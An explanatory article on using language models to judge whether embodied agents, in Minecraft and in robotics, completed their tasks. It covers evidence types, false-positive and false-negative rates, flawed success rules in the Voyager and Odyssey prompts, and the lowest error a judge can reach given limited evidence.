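# Language models as judges of task success for embodied agents: what limited evidence can and cannot show

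## What does it mean for a language model to judge an embodied agent's success?

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in a world through a body. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) applies the term to systems with a visual, virtual or physical form, so the body can be a character in a video game or a robot arm on a table. People give these agents tasks in ordinary language, such as "craft a stone axe" or "move the red apple into the white plate", and after each attempt someone has to decide whether the agent succeeded. Increasingly, a language model makes that decision, usually one that accepts images as well as text. A model in this role is a judge, which papers also call a critic, validator, verifier, evaluator or reward model.

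SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, is a virtual embodied agent. It receives video frames of the game screen and produces key presses and mouse movements, the same interface a human player has. A robot similarly receives camera images and produces motor commands.

Embodied agents often act in environments that, unlike a game of chess, have no built-in score or undisputed result. Minecraft, the block-building game used in much of this research, has no fixed storyline and no particular reward to maximise (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *MineDojo*), and neither does a kitchen. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), Google's announcement of a model that directs robots, ranks knowing when a task is done among the hardest problems in robotics, and gives tightening a light bulb and tying a trash bag as examples. A bulb a quarter-turn short of tight looks a lot like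 a tight one. A single robot-learning experiment can also produce hundreds or thousands of attempts, according to *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), and each one needs a label before anybody can learn from it.

### A person, a script or a model

The obvious way to decide whether an agent succeeded is to have a person watch the recording. The SIMA Team (2025) used human raters in *SIMA 2* for game tasks that were hard to test automatically. Raters don't always agree, so the team collected five independent ratings per video. Human rating works for almost any task, but its expense limits how much gets tested. Navasardyan and colleagues note that people typically compare robot control programs on 20 to 30 real-world trials each, too few to tell them apart with statistical confidence.

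The cheap alternative is a scripted check, a program that tests the success condition directly. It often reads the world state, meaning everything that is true in the game, simulator or room at a given moment, whether or not anyone can see it. Fan and colleagues, whose MineDojo is a collection of thousands of Minecraft tasks, write the check as a function

f(s) → {0, 1}

where s is the current world state and 1 means success. For "craft a gold pickaxe" the function need only look for a gold pickaxe in the agent's inventory. It runs in no time and gives the same answer every time.

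Researchers often call such scripts oracles, but the scripts can contain errors. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, studied model judges mainly on agents that browse the web and operate desktop software. Before using one web benchmark's scripts as a reference, they had to fix text-parsing bugs and checks that didn't match the wording of the task. A Minecraft script can go wrong in the same ways.

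A more basic difficulty is that commercial games don't generally expose their internal state, so the SIMA Team could check the true state only in research environments. For commercial games, they wrote programs that read the on-screen text, look at pixel colours and inspect the agent's own key presses. They later tightened some of these programs by requiring the text to stay on screen for several seconds, which favours an agent that stops because it has finished over one that reaches the goal only in passing. Such programs can only test outcomes that leave a recognisable trace on the screen. A real room gives even less access to its state, because no variable records whether the apple is on the plate.

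Someone also has to write the success condition as a program, which is hard for some tasks. In *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Minecraft benchmark built from players' requests, one player asked for a simple house with a roof. A program that checks for an enclosed space with blocks on top would pass a sealed cube with no door and fail a cabin with an open front. If the program also required a door, it would fail a usable hut with a gap for an entrance. The house-building task in *BEDD* (2023), a dataset of deliberately fuzzy Minecraft tasks, is even harder to specify. It calls for a new house in the style of the village, in an appropriate location, without harming the village, which includes not taking animals out of their pens. The organisers also prefer slight deviations in style to an exact copy of a neighbouring house. Most people could judge the result after a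 short look around, but it is hard to see how anyone would write a program to do it.

Fan and colleagues faced this problem on a large scale. They wrote success functions for 1,581 of their tasks, but another 1,560, which they call creative tasks, have none. One example is "build a haunted house with zombie inside". They trained a model on Minecraft videos to score these tasks by how well a 16-frame clip matches the text of the goal. This was an early version of the third option, the model judge. Many current judges are general-purpose models working from a written prompt, though some developers still train specialised ones.

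Language models are attractive as judges because one judge can serve every task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who survey 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, observe that specifying success by hand takes more work with each task a general-purpose robot takes on. A model judge needs only a new sentence in its prompt for each new task. It can even judge tasks that no human has thought of. In the SIMA Team's self-improvement experiments, one model invented the tasks and another scored the agent's attempts at them.

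Designers who use a language model as the judge give up a fixed rule that anybody can inspect. Andrade and colleagues note that strict rules reject valid solutions and permissive ones encourage brittle behaviour, while a model can interpret the request flexibly but offers no formal guarantee.

### What goes in and what comes out

It helps to write the judge as a function too:

J(g, e) → (v, r, c)

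Here g is the task description and e is the evidence. The outputs are a verdict v (usually success or failure), a set of reasons r, and a confidence score c. Only the verdict is essential. The language model itself returns text, which a few lines of code turn into a verdict that other software can use.

A scripted check with full access evaluates the world state, s, whereas the judge evaluates bounded evidence, e, the limited part of the world's state and history that someone has chosen to show it. If a successful attempt and a failed one produce exactly the same e, the judge cannot tell them apart, however capable the model is, and any verdict it gives on e will be right about one attempt and wrong about the other.

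In Minecraft, the evidence usually consists of the agent's inventory and equipment, its position, nearby blocks and entities (creatures, players and loose items), the last few chat messages, and sometimes a frame from the agent's camera. Some systems define "nearby" technically, as with the agents of Mohan Doss and colleagues, which may look only at the parts of the map the game has currently loaded around them. Designers commonly take snapshots before and after the attempt and give the judge the differences.

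Robot judges depend mostly on camera frames, and designers differ in how many they supply. The apple-and-plate prompt in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) supplies three images. The first two show the scene before and after the task, and the judge must say which state the third matches, so it sees only one frame of the moment it is judging. *RoboJev* (2026) presents an openly released judge that receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from each of the other cameras. In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) give OpenAI's GPT-5 a sequence of 32 frames.

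The distinction between a model judge and a script isn't always clear. The success-detection prompt in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) has a slot for privileged state information alongside the camera images. Part of its success condition is also a physical rule that an object counts as picked up if it touches the gripper and no longer touches the table.

The judges' outputs vary just as much. The apple-and-plate judge must answer only 1 or 0. The judge in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* may answer yes, no or uncertain, so it can abstain. Wu and Gao ask for a yes-or-no verdict, a progress score out of 100, and one short sentence explaining the decision. *RoboJev* rescales the model's internal scores for the words "true" and "false" into a probability that the task was complete when the attempt ended, and uses this as its confidence. An arm that carried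 a cup most of the way and then dropped it has failed, and so has one that did a different task well.

### What people do with the verdict

One use of a success judgment is to decide what the agent does next. A request like "build a house" involves steps such as gathering wood, laying a floor and raising walls, and the agent should start on the walls only once the floor exists. Hansen and Xu describe how Google's robot model checks that one physical task is complete before switching to the next, and retries a failed step without restarting the whole job.

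Researchers also use verdicts to calculate benchmark scores, which report the share of attempts judged successful. Wu and Gao built a system that generates video of what a robot's camera would show if the robot carried out a given series of movements. They used it to compare seven robot control programs across 65 scenes, for a total of 455 attempts, and GPT-5 judged the videos. A state check was impossible because the attempts happened only in generated video, so there were no object positions to look up.

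The remaining use of the judge's verdict is to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, where an agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, the verdict can be the reward. Developers can also keep only the attempts that the judge approved and train the agent to imitate them.

Navasardyan and colleagues observe that in all of these jobs, downstream software typically treats the judge's answer as ground truth. A wrong verdict then goes unflagged and leads to a misplaced step, a misleading score or a failed attempt in the training data.

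### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge calls a success, and a false negative is a successful attempt that the judge calls a failure. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attempts that the judge calls successes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of failed attempts that it calls failures. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge calls successes, so it equals 1 − TNR.

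Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.50 evaluates 100 attempts, of which 50 succeeded and 50 failed. The counts below are averages over many such batches, so some of them end in .5.

| | Judge says success | Judge says failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 47.5 | 2.5 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Real failure | 25 (false positives) | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 72.5 | 27.5 | 100 |

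The judge is right 47.5 + 25 = 72.5 times out of 100. It approves half of all failures, even though an accuracy of 72.5% may seem tolerable for a hard task and a TPR of 0.95 may seem excellent. A benchmark that used this judge would report a success rate of 72.5% for an agent that succeeds half the time. This rate equals the accuracy only because the TNR is exactly 0.50. If a developer kept the approved attempts as training examples, about a third of them (25 out of 72.5) would be failures.

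Accuracy has another defect, which is that it depends on the agent as well as the judge. If p is the share of attempts that really succeeded, then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR.

The same judge's accuracy rises to 90.5% with a strong agent that succeeds 90 times in 100 and drops to 59% with a weak one that succeeds 20 times in 100, even though the judge is equally good in both cases. With the strong agent, a program that always printed "success" would score 90%. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the plain average of TPR and TNR, which is 50% for such a program however often the agent succeeds.

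The judge in the table is hypothetical, but its error rates are close to those of a real model. Among the models that Andrade and colleagues tested on web and desktop agents, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had a TPR of 0.93 and a TNR of 0.51, an instance of the leniency they call agreement bias. The same arithmetic applies to games and robots, but the rates may differ, so someone has to measure them there.

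Wu and Gao measured them on 100 clips of real robots, which human evaluators had labelled as 50 successes and 50 failures, the same split as in the table. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 78 clips. Its TNR was 0.90 and its TPR was 0.66, so it accepted 5 failures and rejected 17 successes. It is slightly more accurate than the imaginary judge, but it rejects successes more often than it accepts failures, which is the opposite pattern. It would report a success rate of 38% when the true rate was 50%. It would work fairly well as a filter for training data, since 5 of the 38 attempts it approved were failures. If it decided when a robot should move on, it would make the robot redo about a third of the jobs it had already finished.

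## How do the judges used in Minecraft reach a verdict?

Unlike most judges of robots, a judge in Minecraft can work from text alone, because software can read much of the game's state directly. Many Minecraft agents act through Mineflayer, a programming library that lets JavaScript code move a character and read the data available to the character's game client, including its inventory, its coordinates and the blocks around it. A few more lines of code can add this information to a judge's prompt. The designer chooses which information to include, and whether to record it only after the attempt or before it as well.

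### Judging from the final state

In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that explores Minecraft with no fixed goal. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposes a task, such as mining three logs, and writes a program to carry it out. When the program stops, another instance of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has done the task. The paper calls this step self-verification, since the same model writes the program and judges the result.

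The judge receives the task, some general advice on how to do it written by the smaller GPT-3.5, and a snapshot of the agent's state after the attempt. The snapshot lists the biome (the type of terrain, such as desert or forest), the time, nearby blocks, health, hunger, position, equipment, inventory and any chest information. Wang and colleagues left out nearby creatures because they considered this information useless for assessing completion. The judge doesn't receive a snapshot from before the attempt or the program's chat and error messages, which go only to the model that writes the code.

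GPT-4 works through the evidence in writing before it gives a true-or-false verdict and, after a failure, a critique that suggests what to do next. The prompt also contains solved examples. In one, the task is to mine three wood logs, and the agent succeeds because it holds two oak logs and two spruce logs. In another, the agent has failed to craft a wooden pickaxe because it has a crafting table, six planks and four sticks but no pickaxe, and the critique gives the recipe. If the task is to mine five iron ore, five pieces of raw iron count as success because the ore yields raw iron when mined, though a crude script that searched the inventory for "iron_ore" would reject that attempt.

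After a success, the system saves the program in a library of skills that later programs can use, and GPT-4 proposes a new task. After a failure, the code-writing model revises its program using the critique. The model gets four rounds in all before the system moves on.

When Wang and colleagues removed the judge and ran the agent again, it discovered 73% fewer kinds of item, a larger drop than when they removed either the chat log or the error messages. This is evidence that the judge was useful, but it doesn't show that the judge was accurate. Without a judge, the agent received no critiques and went through all four rounds on every task, even if its first program had worked. Runs in the main experiments lasted 160 rounds, enough for only 40 tasks at that pace. Even a judge that made frequent mistakes could have saved many of the wasted rounds.

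The judge did not help much by itself, either. Wang and colleagues also gave it to Reflexion, an earlier method in which a model reflects on its failures, and Reflexion still made no wooden tools in three runs.

The Voyager paper reports how often the system retrieved the right skill from its library, on 309 samples, but gives no error rate for the judge. It mentions that the judge sometimes fails, for example by not recognising spider string as a sign that the agent has beaten a spider. Spiders drop string when they die, and the judge has to infer the kill from the string because it isn't told which creatures are near the agent. The prompt has a solved example for zombies, with rotten flesh as the evidence, but none for spiders. This error is a false negative and does fairly little harm, since the agent then tries to kill another spider.

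The restrictions on Voyager's tasks also made judging easier. In the prompt that asks GPT-4 to propose tasks, Wang and colleagues rule out tasks that can't be verified from the player's status alone, such as placing four torches, and ban placing, building, planting and trading altogether. Voyager's judge could therefore usually tell from the inventory whether a task had succeeded. When they wanted the agent to build a house and a Nether portal (a gateway to another dimension), a person judged the results instead, because the version of GPT-4 they could use did not accept images.

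### Judging from the workers' reports

An agent that directs other agents has to judge work done elsewhere on the map. *S-Agents* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) organises Minecraft agents into groups in which a leader assigns jobs, such as mining 17 logs, and the workers report back in chat. GPT-4 judges progress from a prompt containing the task, the conversation since the last round of planning, and the contents of nearby chests. The chest field is usually empty, so the verdict depends mainly on what the workers write.

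The judge may answer "success", "fail" or "unknown". If a worker has only announced that it is starting or replied "Got it!", the right answer is "unknown". Chen and colleagues call this status "ongoing" in their main text, which is a better description because the job has not ended yet. A judge that abstains, by contrast, has found the evidence from a finished attempt inconclusive.

A worker's report can include its inventory as well as a claim of success. In one of the prompt's examples, the job is to craft a wooden pickaxe, but the worker's message lists 11 acacia logs and no equipment, so the judge should conclude that the job has failed. In another, a worker reports that it mined 10 logs but failed to mine 15 irons, and the inventory in its message lists five oak logs and five birch logs. The logs match the claim, but the judge should still fail the combined job because the iron is missing.

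These checks compare different parts of the same worker's messages. They can catch a worker whose summary contradicts its inventory list, but they help much less with the other task Chen and colleagues tried, building a shelter with a stone foundation, wooden walls and a stone ceiling. The prompt has no field for nearby blocks and no picture, so if a builder puts a wall in the wrong place and reports that the wall is finished, nothing else in the evidence will contradict the report. The prompt's rules also allow a verdict based on a single relevant message. This arrangement is cheap to run and works at any distance, but it makes the verdict depend on the honesty and competence of the agent being judged.

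### Comparing the inventory before and after

*ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent built on Voyager's software, with a ready-made library of 223 skills. Its judge sees the agent's inventory from before the attempt as well as after it, along with nearby blocks, creatures, equipment, chests and the chat log from the attempt. In the paper's sample case, the task is to mine one wood log. The inventory was empty before the attempt and held an oak log and an oak sapling afterwards, so the agent must have acquired the log in between.

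The chat log in that sample contains the message "Mined 1 wood log." The prompt's rules don't let the judge use this or any other chat message as a reason to declare a success, though a chat message can be a reason to declare a failure.

This asymmetry makes sense given how programs produce the messages. One program in Voyager's skill library walks to some water, uses a bucket, and then posts "Filled the bucket with water." It never checks the bucket, so the message appears whenever the program reaches that line, even if the bucket is empty. Messages about failure tend to be better evidence, because a program usually posts them after testing for a specific problem. Liu and colleagues give the example of a message that there is no hoe in the inventory, from which the agent can also tell what to do about it.

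Having two inventories should let the judge separate what the agent gained during the attempt from what it already had. The prompt begins with a note that the judge need only check changes in the inventory, but the rules that follow lose most of this benefit because they allow an item the agent already had to count as success. For a crafting task, the judge should declare success if the item is in the current inventory or equipment. For a mining task, it should check whether the item is in the current inventory or has increased in number.

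Suppose the agent had b of the item before the attempt and has a of it afterwards. The mining rule is

success if a > 0 or a > b.

Since b can't be negative, a > b implies a > 0, so the rule reduces to a > 0 and doesn't depend on b. To check whether the agent had mined n of something, a judge would do better to test whether a − b ≥ n, although even this would fail an agent that mined enough logs but had turned some into planks.

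### False positives built into the prompt

Voyager's prompt has similar rules. Each one treats a state of the world as proof that an event happened, even though that state could have had another cause.

| Task | What counts as proof | How a failed attempt can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a wheat seed (Voyager) | Farmland and wheat among the nearby blocks | The agent is standing beside a village farm |
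| Kill a zombie (Voyager) | Rotten flesh in the inventory | The flesh is left over from an earlier kill |
| Eat some food (Voyager) | A full hunger bar | The bar was full before the attempt |
| Craft an item (Odyssey) | The item in the inventory or equipment | The agent already owned one |
| Mine an item (Odyssey) | The item in the inventory, or more of it than before | The agent already had some |
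| Hoe soil or plant a seed (Odyssey) | Farmland or a seed among the nearby blocks | The field was there already |

A more capable model would not fix these errors, because a model that follows its instructions perfectly will make every one of them, and might make fewer if it ignored them. The oddest of the six rules is the one for eating, which treats a full hunger bar as proof that the agent ate. Minecraft doesn't let a player with a full hunger bar eat most foods, so an agent that starts with a full bar will usually fail to eat but pass anyway. A starving agent that eats one carrot has done the task, but its hunger bar still isn't full, so the judge lacks the evidence it was told to look for.

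One could defend some of these rules by arguing that only the end state matters. If a player wants three logs, an agent that already has three can reasonably stop. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025), an extension of Voyager, explicitly adopts this reading by instructing the model that proposes tasks to ask for totals. An agent that has four logs and needs eleven gets the task "gather 11 logs" instead of "gather 7 more", so the wording matches what the judge checks. This works well for logs and pickaxes, but it is hard to extend to planting a seed or killing a zombie, where the point is the action itself.

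None of these papers counts how often the rules cause a wrong verdict, and the rate probably depends on how the rest of the system chooses tasks. Voyager bans planting, so its planting rule should seldom apply, and its preference for new tasks makes it less likely that the agent already has what it is looking for. But Voyager's character keeps its inventory when it dies, so old rotten flesh can stay there indefinitely. Liu and colleagues copied the ban into Odyssey's exploration prompt without the part about planting, and they also gave the agent farming tasks such as hoeing soil. Odyssey's rule about farmland therefore applies to tasks its agent is actually given, and once the agent has made one field, there will often be farmland nearby.

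In Voyager, a false positive also has a lasting effect, because approved programs go into the skill library. If the agent swings at a zombie, misses, and passes because it was already carrying rotten flesh, the system stores the program as a working way to kill zombies, and later programs may call it. This error can therefore make later tasks fail, whereas the spider error delays the current task by a few rounds.

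### Adding a picture

Smyth and Suglia wanted an agent that could build, so its judge had to be able to process images of the results. They replaced Voyager's GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and placed a virtual camera at the character's head, facing the same way. The judge receives one screenshot at the end of each attempt, along with the usual text. Its prompt instructs it to treat the screenshot as the main evidence for any building task.

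The agent controls what the screenshot shows. Smyth and Suglia instruct the code-writing model to move the character to a good viewpoint after it finishes building, but report that it sometimes chose a poor one, so their prompt treats a structure that is out of view as a failure. In the prompt's solved example, the task is to build a wooden pole three blocks high, and the picture shows only rocky ground. The judge's answer is that the agent either didn't build the pole or isn't standing where it can see it. In both cases the verdict is "false", with advice to build the pole and stand in view of it. This policy can reject a correctly built pole, but it is safer than the farmland rule because an agent can fix the error by turning round.

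They tested the system on five structures, with ten attempts at each, and checked the verdicts by hand.

| Structure | Attempts | Successes according to the judge | Successes according to the manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Wall | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Stairs | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Nether portal | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Pyramid | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 18 |

If the matching totals don't hide errors that cancel out, the judge passed 2 of 32 failed builds, for a true negative rate of about 0.94, and rejected no good ones. That is much better than the Qwen3 judge did on web and desktop tasks, but 32 failures is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 1% to 21%.

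Both of the judge's errors were on pyramids. It passed two of the eight failed pyramids and none of the 24 other failures, so the overall rate may be a poor guide to how it would do on complicated structures. The pyramid was supposed to have three square tiers, six, four and two blocks wide. From the ground, a tier of the wrong width is easy to miss, and a pyramid with a hole in the far side can look complete, which is not a concern with a pole.

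Screenshots made little difference when the inventory already showed whether the task was done. Smyth and Suglia also ran a version of Voyager with GPT-4o on the original kind of task, making better and better pickaxes, with and without screenshots. The agent took an average of 19 rounds to make a stone pickaxe either way. An iron pickaxe took 25 rounds without screenshots and 27 with them, and one of the three runs in each condition never produced one. Every part of the agent received the screenshots, so the test doesn't isolate their effect on the judge, but the result is what one would expect if a judge can identify a pickaxe from an inventory list about as well as from a picture.

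### Combining snapshots, chat and a camera frame

MineNPC-Task, the benchmark from Mohan Doss and colleagues that includes the request for a simple house with a roof, combines most of these kinds of evidence. Its agent plays alongside a person. When the player makes a request, a language model splits it into subtasks, typically three to five, and writes a success criterion for each. If a necessary detail is missing, the agent asks the player a single question, such as whether to fetch an iron or a diamond pickaxe. Another model call writes code for the subtask, the code runs through Mineflayer, and the judge compares the outcome with the criterion.

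The system records the agent's state before and after each subtask. Each record has 14 fields. Seven describe the agent's position, health, hunger, equipment, inventory, active potion effects and current movement. Five describe its surroundings: the types of block in range, the visible creatures and other entities, the locations of chests it has recently seen or opened, general conditions such as biome and weather, and the block it is currently interacting with, if any. The last two hold the game time and recent chat messages.

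The system compares the two snapshots to produce a state diff, which shows how the agent's position, inventory, equipment and nearby entities have changed. The judge receives this diff with a short window of recent chat and a frame from the agent's camera. Old rotten flesh no longer misleads a judge that uses the diff properly, because flesh present in both snapshots doesn't appear as a change. The record still leaves out some details, such as the positions of nearby blocks. It lists only their types, so oak planks in the list might be a wall or just blocks placed by mistake.

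Mohan Doss and colleagues also keep a profile of each player, with preferences, known places, habits and reactions to the agent's failures. According to an appendix, the judging module uses this profile to interpret outcomes in light of the player's behaviour. That could help when a request is vague. For example, a record of which building materials a player likes could help the module judge whether a wall is suitable. But using the profile fits poorly with the paper's rule that judging should rest only on evidence from inside the game.

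The verdict is a record called ValidationOutput, which has nine fields. The right-hand column below shows an invented example in which the player asked for 20 oak logs and the agent brought back 14.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| success | Explanation of a success, if there was one | (empty) |
| failure | Explanation of a failure, if there was one | The agent is six logs short |
| state_changes | The important changes in the world | Oak logs: 0 before, 14 after |
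| chat_insights | Relevant chat messages | "No more oak trees in range" |
| suggestions | Advice on repairing or retrying | Search a wider area |
| question_for_player | A question, if something is unclear | Are there other oaks nearby? |
| is_task_completed | The verdict, true or false | false |
| final_result | Summary of the judge's reasoning | Collected 14 of 20 logs |
| confidence_score | Certainty from 0 to 10 | 9 |

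This answer gives more information than Voyager's, so a reader can check whether the changes the judge cites support its verdict. The verdict is still only true or false, so a judge with inconclusive evidence has to pick one and indicate the uncertainty through the confidence score or the question to the player. The paper doesn't define what a 6 or a 9 on the confidence scale means.

If the judge returns a confident success, the agent starts the next subtask. After a failure or a low-confidence verdict, the system shows the player a short repair prompt. The player can then have the agent retry with a changed setting, go back to an earlier step, or wait for guidance, or can give it a new goal. The paper gives no threshold for low confidence. The prompt gives the player a chance to notice when the judge has rejected a good attempt, but a confident false positive doesn't trigger it. If the judge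 returns a confident success when the agent has failed to pick up a pickaxe, the player may not find out until the agent reaches the mine without one.

### What the MineNPC-Task results measure

Mohan Doss and colleagues tried the system with GPT-4o and eight experienced Minecraft players. The players made 44 requests, which the system split into 216 subtasks. The agent failed 71 of them, or 33%. The paper sorts failures into five types:

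- code and execution errors, such as an invalid number of blocks to collect: 24
- missing or misused tools and other inventory problems: 10
- misunderstandings of what the player meant: 7
- references the agent couldn't resolve, such as "the block I'm looking at": 6
- navigation problems: 5

These add up to 52, which leaves 19 failures, more than a quarter of the total, without a stated type.

The five types cover only the agent's mistakes, not the judge's. A completed subtask that the judge rejected would count among the 71 failures, and a failed subtask that it approved would count among the 145 successes. The real failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than 33%, and the study provides no way to tell which.

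In practice, one language model call writes the success criteria as text during planning, and another decides whether the agent has met them. The prompt for the second call, printed in the paper's appendix, casts the model as a "Validation AI Agent" and asks it to evaluate the bot and write a structured report. The paper calls the checks "simple, machine-checkable validators", which sounds like a set of scripts, so readers may worry less than they should about the model's role. Scripts may do some of the checking, since the paper mentions "validator stubs" among its supporting materials, but it prints none of them.

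With no script to inspect, the only way to find out how the MineNPC-Task judge behaves is to compare its verdicts with people's, and the paper reports no such comparison. The evaluation framework in *MCU*, a Minecraft benchmark with 3,452 basic tasks, reached 91.5% alignment with human ratings, but it is a different judge, so that figure doesn't show how well the MineNPC-Task judge agrees with people. Mohan Doss and colleagues recorded the screen and sound of every MineNPC-Task session, so a couple of people could watch the recordings and label 216 subtasks for the comparison in a few days.

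## Which claims can a state diff, a list of nearby objects and a chat window settle?

Comparing the MineNPC-Task judge's verdicts with human labels would show how often the judge is wrong, but not how many of those errors a better model could avoid. Some requested outcomes leave no clear trace in a state diff, a list of nearby objects or a chat window, so even a perfect judge with the same evidence would misjudge some of them.

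### The lowest possible error rate

When a successful attempt and a failed one leave the same evidence, any verdict is wrong about one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help, because a judge that answers "success" with probability q is wrong about the failure with probability q and about the success with probability 1 − q, which add up to 1 for any q.

Engineers apply a similar test to systems that have to detect their own faults. *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (2015) defines a fault as undiagnosable if two endless runs have the same observable events but only one contains the fault. An engineer can check this from a description of the system before building a detector. In the same way, a benchmark designer can read the fields in a judge's evidence and find requests that the evidence can't settle, without running a model.

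Most evidence is less evenly balanced than this, because one outcome is more common than the other. For each body of evidence e, the best a judge can do is give the more common outcome as its verdict and be wrong about the rest. Its error rate is then

lowest error rate = Σₑ min( P(success, e), P(failure, e) )

where P(success, e) is the share of all attempts that succeed and leave evidence e. Statisticians call this the Bayes error. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity*, describe it as a lower bound that no classifier can surpass. It falls to zero only if the classes are completely separable, as Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* For a judge, that means no body of evidence ever follows both a success and a failure.

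One of the requests in MineNPC-Task is "Give 4 cobblestones to player." Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 attempts all end with the same evidence: the agent has four fewer cobblestones, the player is nearby, and the chat window contains the agent's message "here you go". In 70 of them the player received the stones, and in the other 30 the stones stayed on the ground. The lowest possible error rate for a judge that sees only this evidence is min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30.

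The best judge labels every attempt a success and is wrong 30 times. All of its errors are false positives, so on these attempts its true positive rate is 1 and its true negative rate is 0. A judge that labeled every attempt a failure would have no false positives but would be wrong 70 times. If the judge can attach a confidence score to its verdict, the right score for "success" is 0.7.

The judge can't work out that number from the evidence, though. A more careful agent, which always walks up to the player before dropping the stones, might leave the same evidence and succeed 95 times in 100, so the right score would be 0.95. To know which score to give, the judge needs labelled attempts by the agent in question, or at least a good guess about how reliable it is.

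Extra evidence can lower a judge's minimum possible error rate but can't raise it, because the judge can ignore what it doesn't need. In Minecraft a loose item counts as an entity, so cobblestones on the ground may appear in the list of nearby entities. Suppose they appear in 24 of the 30 failures, and in the other 6 they have fallen down a hole and out of range. Suppose also that in 3 of the 70 successes an unrelated cobblestone is lying nearby.

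| Evidence | Delivered | Left on the ground | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose cobblestone in the list | 3 | 24 | Failure | 3 |
| No loose cobblestone in the list | 67 | 6 | Success | 6 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | | 9 |

Adding one field to the evidence reduces the lowest achievable error rate from 30% to 9%. A more capable model with the old evidence could not have gone below 30%. The simplest way to reduce the error rate further is to ask the player whether the stones arrived, and MineNPC-Task's verdict record already has a field for such a question.

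The floor is harder to measure for a real judge. Ishida and colleagues estimate the Bayes error by averaging the smaller of the two class probabilities across examples, which requires a probability for every example. Counting outcomes among identical records won't provide these probabilities, because each Minecraft snapshot includes the game time and the agent's coordinates, and almost no two are identical. Nearly every record would appear once, with one outcome, and the estimated floor would be close to zero. Before counting, someone has to group the records that differ only in irrelevant details.

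For images, Ishida and colleagues get their probabilities from the proportion of people who choose each label. This method wouldn't work for the cobblestones if the people saw only what the judge sees. They might all take "here you go" at face value and be wrong 30 times in 100.

### What players' requests claim

A request often involves several claims. "Use golden pickaxe to mine 5 cobblestone blocks" concerns what the agent ends up with, where it came from and which tool the agent used. The table lists one claim from each of seven requests and one subtask in the MineNPC-Task list.

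| Kind of claim | Request or subtask | Evidence available | What it shows | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | "Harvest 5 wheat" | Inventory before and after | The agent has five more wheat | The inventory is enough, if having the wheat is the point |
| Means | "Use golden pickaxe to mine 5 cobblestone blocks" | Equipment and inventory before and after | The agent has more cobblestone, and held the pickaxe at two moments | A record of the tool in use as each block broke |
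| Place and shape | "Make a 4×2 vertical wall at specified coordinates" | Inventory, types of nearby block, one camera frame | The agent has eight fewer blocks, and there are blocks of that type nearby | The block at each of the eight coordinates |
| Transfer | "Give 4 cobblestones to player" | Inventory, nearby entities, chat | The stones left the agent's inventory, and the player was nearby | The player's inventory, or a record of who picked up the stones |
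| Who caused the change | "Build walls for the house" | Inventory, types of nearby block, one camera frame | The house has walls, if they are in view | A record of who placed each block |
| Lasting condition | "Help plant more seeds" | Inventory, types of nearby block | The agent has fewer seeds, and there is wheat nearby | Another look at the field some time later |
| Side effects | "Harvest wheat and craft bread" | Inventory before and after | The agent has bread | Every block in the area before and after, and a rule about which changes matter |
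| Looking | "Check the maturity of wheat crops at ripened wheat farm" | Position, chat | The agent went to the farm and reported something | The growth stage of each crop, compared with the report |

Possession is the easiest claim to judge because the inventory is a complete list with counts. The Voyager and Odyssey prompts also treat possession as evidence of actions, as does an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a leader agent gives jobs to workers. In that example, stones in a worker's inventory count as proof that the mining is finished, but the evidence would be the same if another worker had mined the stones and handed them over.

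Claims about how an agent did a task came up in practice. Mohan Doss and colleagues saw missing or misused tools in the sessions of four of their eight players, including an agent that harvested with a pickaxe. Their snapshots record what the agent is holding before and after a subtask, so an agent that switched from a golden pickaxe to an iron one, mined the blocks and switched back would look as if it had used the golden one throughout. Wear would be a useful clue, since a pickaxe normally loses a point of durability for each block it mines, but they describe the inventory field only as a list of items with counts.

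The state diff shows eight fewer blocks in the agent's inventory whether it built a four-by-two wall, a two-by-four wall, a flat strip or a heap. The list of nearby block types can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't include positions. A camera frame can often show the shape, but it is a poor way to tell whether the wall is one block too far to the left. A script could check the eight coordinates almost instantly, so there is little reason to use a language model for this claim.

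In MineNPC-Task, the agent plays alongside a person, so the question of who caused a change comes up constantly. Five of the eight players completed a task that had previously failed by simplifying the goal, clarifying details or guiding the agent by hand. If a player finishes the walls of a house the agent was building, the house looks the same as if the agent had done all the work. If the judge knows how many blocks the walls contain, the agent's inventory provides some evidence, because it should have lost about that many if the agent built them.

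When a task calls for a lasting condition, judging its success partly means judging the future. Seeds in the ground satisfy "Help plant more seeds" for now, but the player presumably wants wheat, and somebody may trample the field before it grows. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training from human feedback, argues that feedback can mislead whenever the evaluator is very uncertain about what has happened or what will happen next. More cameras would help with uncertainty about the present, but the judge would still have to wait to see whether the wheat grows, or forecast it.

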